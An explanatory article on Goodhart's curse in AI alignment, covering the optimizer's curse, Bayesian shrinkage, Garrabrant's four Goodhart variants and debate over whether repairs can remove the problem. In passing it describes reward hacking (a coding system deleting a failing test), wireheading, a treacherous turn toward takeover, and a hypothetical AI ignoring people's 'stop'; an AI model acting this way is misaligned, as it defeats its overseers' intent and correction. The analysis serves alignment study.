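# Goodhart's curse in AI alignment, and whether optimisation makes it permanent

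## What Goodhart's curse says and the two ideas it joins

Goodhart's curse is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An agent that maximises an imperfect measure of what people want tends to pick options that the measure rates too highly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, coined the name. Goodhart's curse combines Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics, with the optimizer's curse, a theorem from decision analysis.

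V is the true value of an outcome, meaning what people actually want from it. U is the proxy, the score that the agent maximises instead, usually because nobody can write V down or measure it directly. An agent that chooses whatever has the highest U will tend to choose something whose U is higher than its V. Yudkowsky stresses in the Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* that the agent needs no ill will for this to happen. It is only looking for very large values of U, and those occur unusually often where the measure is wrong.

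How much this matters depends on what happens to V. V might turn out slightly lower than the agent's score, or the agent might do more damage the harder it searches. Alignment researchers disagree about which to expect from advanced AI and whether engineers could ever remove the problem.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made his observation in 1975 while discussing British monetary policy. Goodhart (2006), in an article on the European Central Bank, repeated that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose that bank deposits have long risen and fallen with spending. A central bank that notices the pattern may try to restrain spending by restricting deposits. Banks and their customers then find other ways to hold and lend money, so deposits shrink while spending carries on.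 The pattern was real, but it held only while nobody tried to use it to control spending. Goodhart has since called the remark "a throwaway line in a speech", in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is usually, and correctly, attributed to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, places the sentence on page 308. Strathern credited Hoskin with the law's name, and he had published much the same thought a year earlier. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's example was exam results. The more everyone expects students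 to get an upper second, the less an upper second reveals about any one student.

Strathern's sentence is also broader than Goodhart's. Goodhart was describing a correlation that a government tries to exploit, and he claimed only a tendency. Strathern's covers any measure and allows no exceptions.

In the standard examples, somebody learns how the measure works and adapts to it. Arbital gives the example of a rule requiring banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, under a particular definition of reserves. Accountants soon arrange balance sheets to meet the definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether a bank is sound. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which rewarded them for writing longer programs. The other half of Goodhart's curse can make a measure fail even when nobody games it or reacts to it.

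### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The winner's curse comes from the study of auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it in a 1971 paper on competitive bidding for the petroleum industry. In a simple example, an item is worth exactly $10 to every bidder. Each bidder estimates its worth with some random error, typically about $2 either way, and bids the estimate. No bidder is biased, since each is as likely to estimate low as high. But the highest bid wins, and it probably contains a large upward error. With ten such bidders, the winning bid averages about $13, so over repeated auctions winners overpay by about $3 on average.

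James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, extended the same reasoning from auctions to decisions of every kind. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), traces the term to them. In their set-up, a decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate.

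*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a three-line proof. Here, the winner is the option with the highest score, and the best option is the one with the highest true value.

1. The winner's score minus the winner's true value is at least as large as the winner's score minus the best option's true value, because no option has a higher true value than the best one.
2. That second quantity is at least as large as the best option's score minus the best option's true value, because no option has a higher score than the winner.
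3. The last quantity is simply the error on one particular option. It averages zero, because the truth and not the luck of the scores determines which option is best.

So the winner's overestimate averages zero or more. In practice it is more than zero whenever luck has some say in which option wins.

The size of the overestimate depends on how many options the agent compares. If the options are all equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Smith and Winkler went no further than ten, but the same calculation gives 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000. The overestimate keeps growing, but slowly, and only about doubles between ten options and a thousand.

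This kind of error is worst when the options are equally good, because their scores then differ only by luck. Smith and Winkler also tried three options whose true values lay a fixed distance apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a fault in their simulation had made the original figures too optimistic. A clear lead in true value still protects the decision maker, but it has to be larger than those figures suggested. With options one standard deviation apart, the corrected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, and the decision maker picks the truly best option 73% of the time. With options three standard deviations apart, disappointment falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

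Errors that the options share, such as a mistake in a common assumption, also do less damage, because they shift every score together and so don't affect which option the agent picks. Suppose that two equally good options each receive a score that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one score is too high, and the agent will pick an option with such a score. If the errors always move together, the chance is 50%, and the chosen option's score is not too high on average.

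Yudkowsky drew on such results when he listed what an agent would need to search a very large set of options safely. It needs highly precise estimates, errors that are mostly shared across the options, or a best option that leads the others by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. Without any of these, it needs good prior knowledge of how valuable options tend to be and how noisy its estimates are.

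### A choice among ten options

The problem gets much worse when some scores are noisier than others. Yudkowsky's entry gives a small example in which an agent faces ten options. Five are truly worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

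The highest score among the five good options will typically be around 12.3, which is 10 plus 1.16 times the error of 2. Each bad option has about a 37% chance of scoring above that. The chance that all five bad options score lower is 0.63 to the fifth power, or roughly 10%, so the agent picks a bad option about nine times in ten. The best score among the bad options averages about 96, but an agent that picks that option gets −20.

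The agent's method ranks a wild guess of 96 above a careful estimate of 12, and a large enough set of wild guesses will nearly always contain a high one. The agent is therefore misled even though nothing in this example is trying to deceive it. The optimizer's curse becomes Goodhart's curse when the agent maximises U, a flawed approximation of human values. Maximising U then favours the regions where the approximation is least reliable, whatever the true value there.

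### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy along with the curse. It starts from a distinction that a commenter on lukeprog's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* picked out of their paper. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but a decision maker knows only the estimate and wants to know what true value to expect given it. A very high estimate is more likely to come from a good option with a lucky error than from an option that is that good, so the expected true value is lower than the estimate.

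To work out how much lower, the decision maker needs a prior, which is a statement of how true values are spread before she has looked at any scores. If the prior and the errors both follow normal curves, the correction is:

adjusted score = prior mean + k × (U − prior mean), where k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(error))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and the factor k lies between 0 and 1. When errors are small compared with the real differences among options, k is close to 1 and the score barely changes. When errors are much larger than those differences, k is close to 0 and the adjusted score is close to the prior mean. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the prior mean "shrinkage".

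In the ten-option example, the true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, which can serve as the prior. For the good options, k is 225/229, or 0.98, so a typical best score falls from about 12.3 to 12.0. For the bad options, k is 225/10,225, or 0.022, so a typical best score falls from about 96 to −2.8. The good option now wins easily. To beat it, a bad option would need a raw score of about 770, nearly eight standard deviations above the bad option's true value, which practically never happens.

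The agent here knows the exact spread of true values and exactly how noisy each score is. Yudkowsky doubts that an agent searching a very large space could rely on knowledge that good. But when the knowledge is right, the adjusted scores are not too high on average, so the correction fully removes the optimizer's curse in its original form.

Correcting the estimates does not always change the decision. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal tested the method on a simulated charity evaluator that compares 30 interventions. The true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50. Without the correction, the evaluator overestimated the top intervention by about 50 lives in the median run. With the correction (k = 0.8), overestimates and underestimates were equally common. But the formula shrank every score by the same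 proportion, so the ranking stayed the same and the evaluator still chose the same intervention.

titotal then made half of the interventions "speculative", with errors four times as large and true effects no better on average. The uncorrected evaluator chose a speculative intervention 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative ones altogether would have saved nearly twice as many lives. With the correction, k was 0.8 for the well-evidenced interventions and 0.2 for the speculative ones, and the evaluator now chose a well-evidenced one about 90% of the time and did better than under any of the cruder rules. Shrinkage earns its keep when some scores deserve more trust than others.

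### Disappointment, shortfall and harm

People use the word "curse" for at least three different outcomes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

- **Disappointment:** the chosen option is worth less than its score.
- **Shortfall:** the chosen option is worth less than the best option available.
- **Harm:** further optimisation of the proxy lowers true value. True value may fall only from its peak, leaving the agent still better off than when it started, or it may fall below the starting point.

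Businesses that run experiments often encounter the first two. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied companies that try several versions of a product on different customers and then adopt the version with the best results. They found that disappointment equals shortfall plus the difference between the winner's score and the true value of the best version. Suppose the winning version scores 12 but is really worth 8, while another version is really worth 10. Disappointment is 4. Shortfall accounts for 2 of that, because the company adopted the wrong version, and the other 2 is the amount by which the winning score exceeds even the best version's true value.

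The two parts call for different treatment, so a company that removes its disappointment has not necessarily made a better choice. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting, which judges the winner on data that played no part in selecting it, gave the least biased forecasts when the versions were similar. But no method beat the uncorrected averages at keeping shortfall low, because those use all of the data to find the best version.

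Whether there is also harm depends on what happens as the search gets more intense. The standard example of disappointment without harm comes from Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky credits in his entry. Suppose that true value and score are normally distributed and positively correlated. If an agent picks the option with the highest score, the option's true value will fall short of that score. But the true value will probably still be very high, and the highest score remains the best guide the agent has.

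For example, suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score includes an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of any score is then error.

| Options searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Disappointment | Best true value on offer | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
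| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

(The figures are averages, rounded separately.) Disappointment and shortfall grow with every increase in the search, but so does the winner's true value, which rises from 0 to 2.29. Disappointment therefore does not imply harm, however large it becomes, and an agent that stopped early to avoid it would end up with less.

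The ten-option example gives the opposite result. Suppose the agent draws some of the ten options at random and takes the one with the highest score. If it draws only one, it gets −5 on average. If it draws two, it gets about −3, because comparing the scores gives it slightly better than even odds of ending up with a good option. With three it is back to about −5, with five it gets −10, and with all ten it gets −17. True value peaks at two options and then falls well below what the agent would get by choosing blindly.

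Both agents maximise unbiased scores, but the errors in those scores are distributed differently. In Garrabrant's case every option's score is equally noisy, so a high score remains good evidence of high value. In Yudkowsky's example the worst options have by far the noisiest scores, so beyond a certain point a higher score is evidence of a worse option. titotal's speculative charities fall in between. Their scores are noisier but they are no worse on average, so an evaluator who doesn't correct for the noise suffers a large shortfall but still does better than a random pick. Whether an AI system's proxy is more like Garrabrant's case or Yudkowsky's example depends on the proxy and can't be determined from the definition of the curse.

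### The same choice in a language model

Much of the evidence on that question comes from language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Developers commonly train them on human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score predicting how much people would like it. They then adjust the language model, step by step, so that its answers earn higher scores. Here U is the reward model's score and V is how good the answers really are. The reward model was trained on only a limited number of judgements of V, made by people who can make mistakes.

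Engineers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is almost exactly Smith and Winkler's decision problem, with answers as the options.

Developers train a model by following the slope of a score, making small changes to the model that raise it, rather than by choosing from a list of answers. Yudkowsky argues that this is still selection, over a set of possible behaviours too large to list, and that a slope computed from a flawed score will lead towards the flaws.

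To compare these methods, researchers need a measure of optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for a high score. For picking the best of n, they can use n. For training, they often use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer, they divide the adjusted model's probability of giving it by the original model's, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the adjusted model's answers. It is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers it used to give rarely.

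The two measures can be converted into each other. If no two answers tie, picking the best of n moves the distribution by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. Researchers can therefore plot true value against distance from the original model for both methods on the same axes, and any harm appears where the curve turns down.

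## How alignment researchers adopted the term and then divided it

Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, is undated, but the term was in use by 24 September 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) listed a new post called "The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse". The post's author, Scott Garrabrant, worked at MIRI, an alignment research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. By the end of the year Garrabrant had gone back to the older name, Goodhart's law, and was dividing the idea into four types.

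### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky argued that hard optimisation tends to magnify any error in how people define a goal. He expected this to get worse as AI systems became more capable, because a more capable system searches more options and can find smaller loopholes. A mistake that does no damage in a weak system could therefore ruin a strong one. He compared alignment to building rockets, where enormous pressures break parts that would hold in ordinary engineering. He supported his argument with small examples, not a proof or an experiment.

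Yudkowsky also distinguished two places where errors can enter. T is the formal target, which the developers have told the AI to estimate in the hope that it equals V, and U is the AI's current estimate of T. Suppose that developers want people to be happy and tell an AI to produce smiles. If the AI overestimates how many smiles a plan would produce, the error is in U, and the AI can correct it by learning more about the world. There is also an error in T, because smiles are not the same thing as happiness, so the AI could know everything about smiles and still have the wrong goal. His definition of the curse covers both.

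Yudkowsky wrote that the conditions under which the curse applies had "not yet been written out in a convincing way". He knew from Garrabrant's example of normally distributed values and scores that an imperfect proxy (U) can still be the best guide to true value (V). He thought smiles worked differently. An AI that maximised smiles might cover the world in microscopic smiley faces, which would make nobody happy. An AI that maximised happiness would produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only one for every 10³⁰ that were possible. Maximising V therefore still produces a fairly good score on U, but maximising U produces nothing of value on V. Yudkowsky guessed that U in such cases has many peaks, including one at the best outcome for V, but that its highest peak is somewhere else. He offered this as a hint rather than a testable condition.

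Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, compared the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted until a neural network misjudges them. If an AI estimates human values with a neural network and can also choose what the network sees, it can search for inputs that score highly for no good reason. This search requires inputs with many adjustable details, and Garrabrant's example has only two variables, which may be why nothing goes wrong there. Mind also pointed out that if true value has a ceiling and the errors do not, error will account for most of the score of the most promising options. The gap between score and true value then keeps growing, but this alone does not make true value fall, and mathematicians later worked out when it does.

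### Garrabrant's three levels

In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Garrabrant took Yudkowsky's definition as given and identified three mechanisms behind the curse. Level 1 is the ordinary optimizer's curse, in which the highest score probably contains a lucky error.

Level 2 does not depend on luck. Garrabrant's example uses whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely. The score U is the number itself, and the true value V is the remainder after dividing it by 1,000, so V equals U except at 1,000, where V is 0. The correlation between them is 0.994, so anyone who checked the proxy on a sample of ordinary cases would think it nearly perfect. But an agent free to choose any number to maximise U will choose 1,000, where the true value is 0.

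The damage depends on how far the agent searches. Suppose that it draws numbers at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest.

| Numbers drawn | Average score of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 499 |
| 30 | 968 | 939 |
| 100 | 991 | 895 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 367 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 7 |

True value peaks at about 30 draws. By 1,000 draws the agent does worse than if it had taken the first number it saw, although its score has risen throughout. Measuring each score more carefully would not help, because every score is exact. The agent fails because it doesn't know that the relationship between U and V changes at the very top.

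Garrabrant thought a second example was more realistic. U and V are again normally distributed and positively correlated, but physical limits rule out every option outside a large disc centred on zero. A modest search finds options that are high on both. A very long search reaches the point on the disc's edge where U is highest and V is zero. The physical limits then determine the agent's choice, and the correlation no longer matters.

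Level 3 involves another agent with a different goal. Garrabrant's example is again a programmer paid by the line of code, who wants to be paid for doing nothing and writes a script that generates thousands of useless lines. The programmer only needs to make the highest-scoring outcomes serve their own goal, because the employer will select those. Garrabrant thought this mechanism was the main explanation for Goodhart's original law. He also applied it to the "treacherous turn", a scenario in which an AI behaves well while it is too weak to take over and pursues its own goals once it can.

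### Four variants under an older name

Garrabrant later marked that post as out of date and pointed readers to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which he published on 30 December 2017. The new post used the term "Goodhart's law" instead of "Goodhart's curse" and added a fourth mechanism, but its subject was still how a proxy fails when someone optimises it. In MIRI's short announcement *New paper* (2018), he explained that David Manheim had helped to turn the post into a paper.

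Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who has a goal (V) but can observe only a metric (U). The regulator allows only states of the world where the metric is at or above some threshold, and raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the metric and the goal.

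In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height. Taller players tend to be better, but a coach who expects the tallest players to be as good as their height suggests will usually be disappointed.

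Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric so high that the old relationship no longer holds, as in the mod 1000 example. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The regulator's model may be too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can measure and the gauge starts to read low. With more data from the ordinary range, the regulator might discover the curve, but not how the gauge behaves in a storm.

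Causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene in the world, not just select from it. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one does not cause rain. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an energy planner who builds windmills wherever a model predicts strong wind. Enough windmills in one place slow the wind, and the model's predictions fail. The planner may have understood the wind perfectly beforehand, so this variant does not require a mistaken belief.

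In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the metric. The familiar example, possibly untrue, is that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant also give a model in which nobody responds to an incentive. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some unrelated quantity X. Another agent moves first and keeps only the states where its own goal multiplied by X is large. If the agent's goal and X both average zero, this achieves little on its own, because a large product can mean that both are high or that both are far below zero. The regulator then selects for a high metric, which favours states with a high X. Among the states the other agent kept, those also tend to be high on that agent's goal.

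Manheim, replying to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the scheme, said he and Garrabrant had already acknowledged that the adversarial variant was less clear than the others and needed more work.

The variants classify how a proxy fails but don't measure the resulting harm. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills weakens the correlation between their scores on two different tests. This is causal Goodhart, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that the pupils may be no worse off. In their regressional model, the goal even keeps rising on average as the regulator raises the threshold. Showing that optimisation causes harm therefore requires measuring the goal itself, not just finding that its correlation with the metric has broken.

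### Two meanings of "Goodhart's curse"

Garrabrant had stopped using Yudkowsky's term, but others had not. Worley (2019) kept "Goodhart's curse" and cited Yudkowsky for it in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, which first circulated in 2018. Worley equated the curse with regressional Goodhart and set the other variants aside as more general cases that the argument didn't need.

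Regressional Goodhart concerns noise around a goal. Yudkowsky's curse is much broader, because it also covers mistakes in defining the goal, such as asking for smiles when people want happiness, and those need not resemble noise. Worley's own illustrations don't fit the narrower meaning either. In one, officials in Hanoi under French rule paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. In Garrabrant's scheme this is adversarial Goodhart.

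Worley's definition is also stronger than Yudkowsky's in one respect. Worley says that optimisation implicitly maximises the divergence between the measure and the target, whereas Yudkowsky wrote only that it seeks out places where the measure is too high. The difference matters because the measure, U, is the sum of the target, V, and the error. An agent that maximises U will accept a point of real value as readily as a point of error, so it mostly gets whichever is easier to find.

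These differences affect what it would mean for the curse to be permanent. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, called some forms of the problem "unavoidable due to the nature of metrics". For the regressional variant, this is plainly true in one sense, because a noisy metric will sometimes rank the wrong option first, so some shortfall will remain. But this does not mean that optimising the metric does harm, and in the normal case it does good.

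A Bayesian correction like Smith and Winkler's can remove even the disappointment, and Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which it also leads to a better choice. In their example, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and every score is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An agent that takes the highest of ten scores nearly always picks an option whose score was 10 too high, and that option is worth 1.12 on average. A Bayesian agent can infer the direction of each error, because a score of 11 almost certainly means a true value of 1 and a score of −8 a true value of 2. It can therefore choose the best of all ten options, which is worth 1.54 on average.

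Demski and Garrabrant say this is hard to rely on because the calculation is often too large to carry out and, as Yudkowsky also warned, the agent's prior may be wrong. Still, "cannot be avoided" is too strong a claim about disappointment, although it is correct about shortfall under a noisy metric.

Correcting for noise brings U closer to T, the formal target. If T is wrong, the correction brings the agent closer to the wrong goal, and optimisation could then do serious harm. But noise in a metric doesn't prove that T must be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant observe that none of the four problems would arise for a system that optimised what people want directly. Whether anyone can build such a system depends on how well people can specify their values or point an AI towards them, not on regression to the mean. Yudkowsky and Worley both give further arguments that repairs will fail, and those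 need to be judged separately. An argument that starts from "every imperfect measure is noisy" and ends with "every powerful AI will go badly wrong" uses "the curse" in two different senses.

### Which failures appear first

Demski and Garrabrant also suggested that as optimisation gets stronger, the variants tend to appear in a rough order: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. If so, tests on weak systems will mostly reveal the milder problems. A developer who tested the mod 1000 proxy with 10 draws and then with 30 would see true value rise from about 900 to 939, and would have no reason to expect it to fall to 367 with 1,000 draws.

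Adversarial problems could be even harder to catch in advance, because an adversary has reason to behave until the tests are over. The adversary does not have to come from outside. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough search space will contain some adversarial options, such as a plan or program built to look good to whoever is choosing. A weak search would be unlikely to find one.

The order is plausible for a single system that searches harder and harder, but it is not a general rule. The rat catchers of Hanoi, for example, defeated a bounty without much optimising power. Demski and Garrabrant offer the order as a rough tendency and give no measurements to support it.

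They are also unsure that four categories are enough. Their difficult case is wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the work the signal was supposed to reward. This might be extremal Goodhart, since the highest rewards occur only in unusual situations where someone has tampered with the signal. It might be causal, since the tampering breaks the link between reward and good work. Or, they suggest, it might be a fifth kind or something else entirely.

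### Other names for the same problem

Later writers mostly kept the idea but used other names for it. Demski and Garrabrant use "Goodhart's law" to describe how optimisation magnifies small differences between what people say they want and what they really want, which is very close to what Yudkowsky called the curse. LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment writing appears, now hosts Yudkowsky's entry, including his remark about the missing conditions. A comment on the entry links to later work on those conditions by Drake Thomas and a colleague. LessWrong's separate entry on Goodhart's law relies on Garrabrant's four variants and applies the law directly to powerful AI. It gives the example of a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and began making large numbers of tiny ones.

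Machine-learning researchers have their own terms, including "overoptimization", which Manheim and Garrabrant use at the start of their paper. It means pushing a metric so far that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". The term therefore covers cases where true value has merely stopped rising as well as cases where it is falling.

"Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, uses "proxy gaming" in much the same way in its newsletter. Its example is a social media platform that recommends whatever keeps people on the site, assuming that they stay longer for better content. They may also stay because a post has made them angry. "Proxy failure" is a broader term that some writers also apply to organisations and living things.

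None of these terms means quite the same as Goodhart's curse. If a reward model scores one of a chatbot's answers two points too high through random error, and the system selects that answer because of the error, the result is the kind of disappointment Smith and Winkler described, but nobody would call it reward hacking. If a coding system deletes a failing test on its first attempt so that its program appears to work, that is reward hacking, although the system has hardly searched at all. An experiment on either problem is evidence about Goodhart's curse only if the researchers also measured true value, or something much closer to it than the score.

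## The argument that every repair leaves the curse in place

Most proposals for avoiding Goodhart's curse give the agent something extra, such as knowledge, doubt or caution. Yudkowsky argued that people have to define the extra part too, and that a powerful agent will tend to find any mistake in the definition.

### Yudkowsky's regress

Suppose developers tell an AI to treat U as an estimate of the formal target, T, and to improve that estimate as it learns. As with smiles and happiness, learning brings U closer to T but does not reduce any difference between T and V, because the AI has no instruction to look beyond T.

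The developers probably made a mistake in T, but this step also assumes that the mistake matters, which is less certain. If T gives a bad option a score that is too high but still mediocre, the AI will never choose it. The mistake does serious damage only if it raises a bad option's score above those of all the good ones.

Developers might try to guard against such mistakes with moral uncertainty, where the AI considers many possible versions of the goal and avoids plans that would turn out badly under some of them. They hope that the AI will be unsure wherever their definition of the goal, T, is wrong. But the AI is unsure where it lacks information about T, and T can be wrong where the AI has all the information it needs. The AI's uncertainty is therefore another imperfect proxy, this time for the developers' mistakes.

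In Yudkowsky's example, T defines human values by reference to the human brain. A young AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people say and do as evidence about T. If someone warns it not to kill the cat, it takes notice. Later the AI scans a brain in detail and works out exactly what it should do according to T, which is to give people heroin, because under this definition heroin is what brains want most. The AI is now certain, so it carries on even when people shout "stop!", because their shouting tells it nothing new about T.

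Some invented numbers show how the protection disappears. Suppose the AI rates each plan by its estimated value minus twice its uncertainty. A plan to improve people's health, with an estimated value of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, rates 8. The heroin plan, with an estimated value of 30 and an uncertainty of 15, rates 0, so the AI chooses the health plan. After the scan, both uncertainties fall almost to zero, the plans rate about 10 and 30, and the AI chooses heroin. T was wrong from the beginning, and only the AI's uncertainty had kept it from choosing the heroin plan. The example assumes that the AI is uncertain about what T recommends but never about whether T is the right goal.

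If developers made the AI's doubt permanent, nothing people did could count as evidence to resolve it, so the AI would again have no reason to listen when they object. The AI could instead consider a very wide range of possible values, including something close to V, and refuse any plan that looks terrible under any one of them. Yudkowsky expected that an AI this cautious might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to add exceptions for cases that seemed safe, and the AI's search would find any flaws in them.

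This last step assumes that no amount of caution is strict enough to cover every mistake yet loose enough to let the AI do useful work. Yudkowsky raised this as a practical worry, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Developers could restrict an AI with a narrow job to a short list of familiar actions and lose very little. Yudkowsky also thought that milder optimisation, or staying close to plans people had already approved, could prevent much of the damage if it worked most of the time, although a flaw in the definition of "mild" or "close" might bring the curse back.

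### Worley's general version

In *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019), Worley extended the argument to most of the alignment methods then under discussion. These included inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behaviour, and a cooperative version, in which an AI and a person work together towards a goal that only the person knows. They also included debate, in which AIs argue and a person judges which is right, and HCH, in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same.

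Worley objected that all these methods apply optimisation pressure to something people can observe, which is never exactly what they want. The first two optimise the values that the AI has inferred. In debate and HCH, people select an AI that they believe does what they want. Worley concluded that such methods are unlikely to succeed "in the limit of optimization pressure", meaning as the search becomes stronger without end, but allowed that careful versions of debate and HCH might escape the curse.

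Worley doubted the usual solutions. A Bayesian correction made without perfect information only moves the distortion into the correction. Optimising the target directly is impossible if observations are all people have. Weaker optimisation might do no better than picking at random. The remaining option was practical measures that shrink the problem until people can ignore it, which Worley found unexciting but possibly the best available.

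Worley's illustration came from childhood. From about the age of 11, Worley tried to do everyday things faster to have time for more. Better ways of eating breakfast cereal saved perhaps a minute in a morning routine that lasted over an hour and already included a lot of waiting. The effort outweighed the savings, and Worley gave up after a couple of years. Worley could stop because the original goal was still in view, whereas an AI might carry on long after people had noticed that something was wrong. A commenter rightly replied that this was unfortunate but wasn't the optimizer's curse. Worley lost out because of the effort spent searching, not by choosing something that a faulty score had made look good.

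### How much damage the argument predicts

Another commenter under Worley's post pointed out that Goodhart's curse also applies to buying apples. A shopper who picks the best-looking apples will tend to pick some that look better than they taste. Nobody expects this to end in catastrophe, so showing that the curse applies to debate or HCH isn't enough to show that either would. Some designs leave more room for error and correction than others.

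The same commenter questioned whether weak optimisation amounts to choosing at random, since a person who helps with a blog post without trying their hardest does not type random words. Garrabrant's example with the numbers from 0 to 1,000 supports this point, because a modest search there did far better than a random pick. Worley answered that weak optimisation reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, and would help only if it put a finite limit on the error however strong the optimisation pressure became. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions, are meant to provide such a limit.

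A third criticism concerned disappointment. A commenter asked why anyone should mind if an AI expects a "super duper Utopia" and delivers a mere utopia. The commenter imagined an AI that can compare any two plans but has no idea how good either is. This AI can never be disappointed, because it never expects anything, yet it would make the same investments and give the same advice as an ordinary AI with the same ranking. Worley conceded that the curse in its technical form needs a score, but suspected that something similar holds for rankings and knew of no proof.

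The thought experiment shows that removing disappointment does not make anyone safer. In Yudkowsky's ten-option example, an agent that kept the ranking but discarded the scores would still pick a bad option nine times in ten. Its choices would be just as harmful, and it would have no predictions to compare with the results to notice the harm. The commenter accepted this and was equally worried about either AI having the wrong goal.

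Worley also argued that errors compound over repeated choices until people are worse off than if they had never started. This doesn't follow from the optimizer's curse. In Garrabrant's normal case, the option chosen from ten scores 2.18 on average and is worth 1.09. After 100 such choices, an agent will have expected about 218 and received about 109. Its shortfall and its gain have both grown a hundredfold. For errors to compound into harm, early mistakes would have to spoil later options, for example by using up something irreplaceable.

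One commenter claimed that people who optimise still do better on average than those who don't, as long as some options are better than others. The commenter wasn't sure what assumptions about the errors this required, but thought they were fairly weak. But those assumptions fail in the ten-option example, where a full search does worse than a blind pick.

Optimisation therefore does harm if the measure ranks some options highest that are actually bad, and the agent's search reaches one of them. Suppose a fixed fraction of options are flawed in this way, and the agent draws options at random and takes the one with the highest score. It will choose a flawed option whenever it draws at least one.

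| Options searched | Chance of a flawed choice if 1 in 1,000 is flawed | Chance if 1 in 1,000,000 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 1,000,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A repair that makes flaws a thousand times rarer makes a search of 1,000 options almost safe but doesn't help a search of a billion. Worley was concerned with the bottom row of the table, where the size of the repair no longer matters, while the critics were asking about the rows above it. Real systems might reach a flaw much sooner than the table suggests, because training follows the slope of a score instead of drawing options at random. But a repair that removes every flaw from a limited set of actions makes the chance of reaching a flaw zero in every row.

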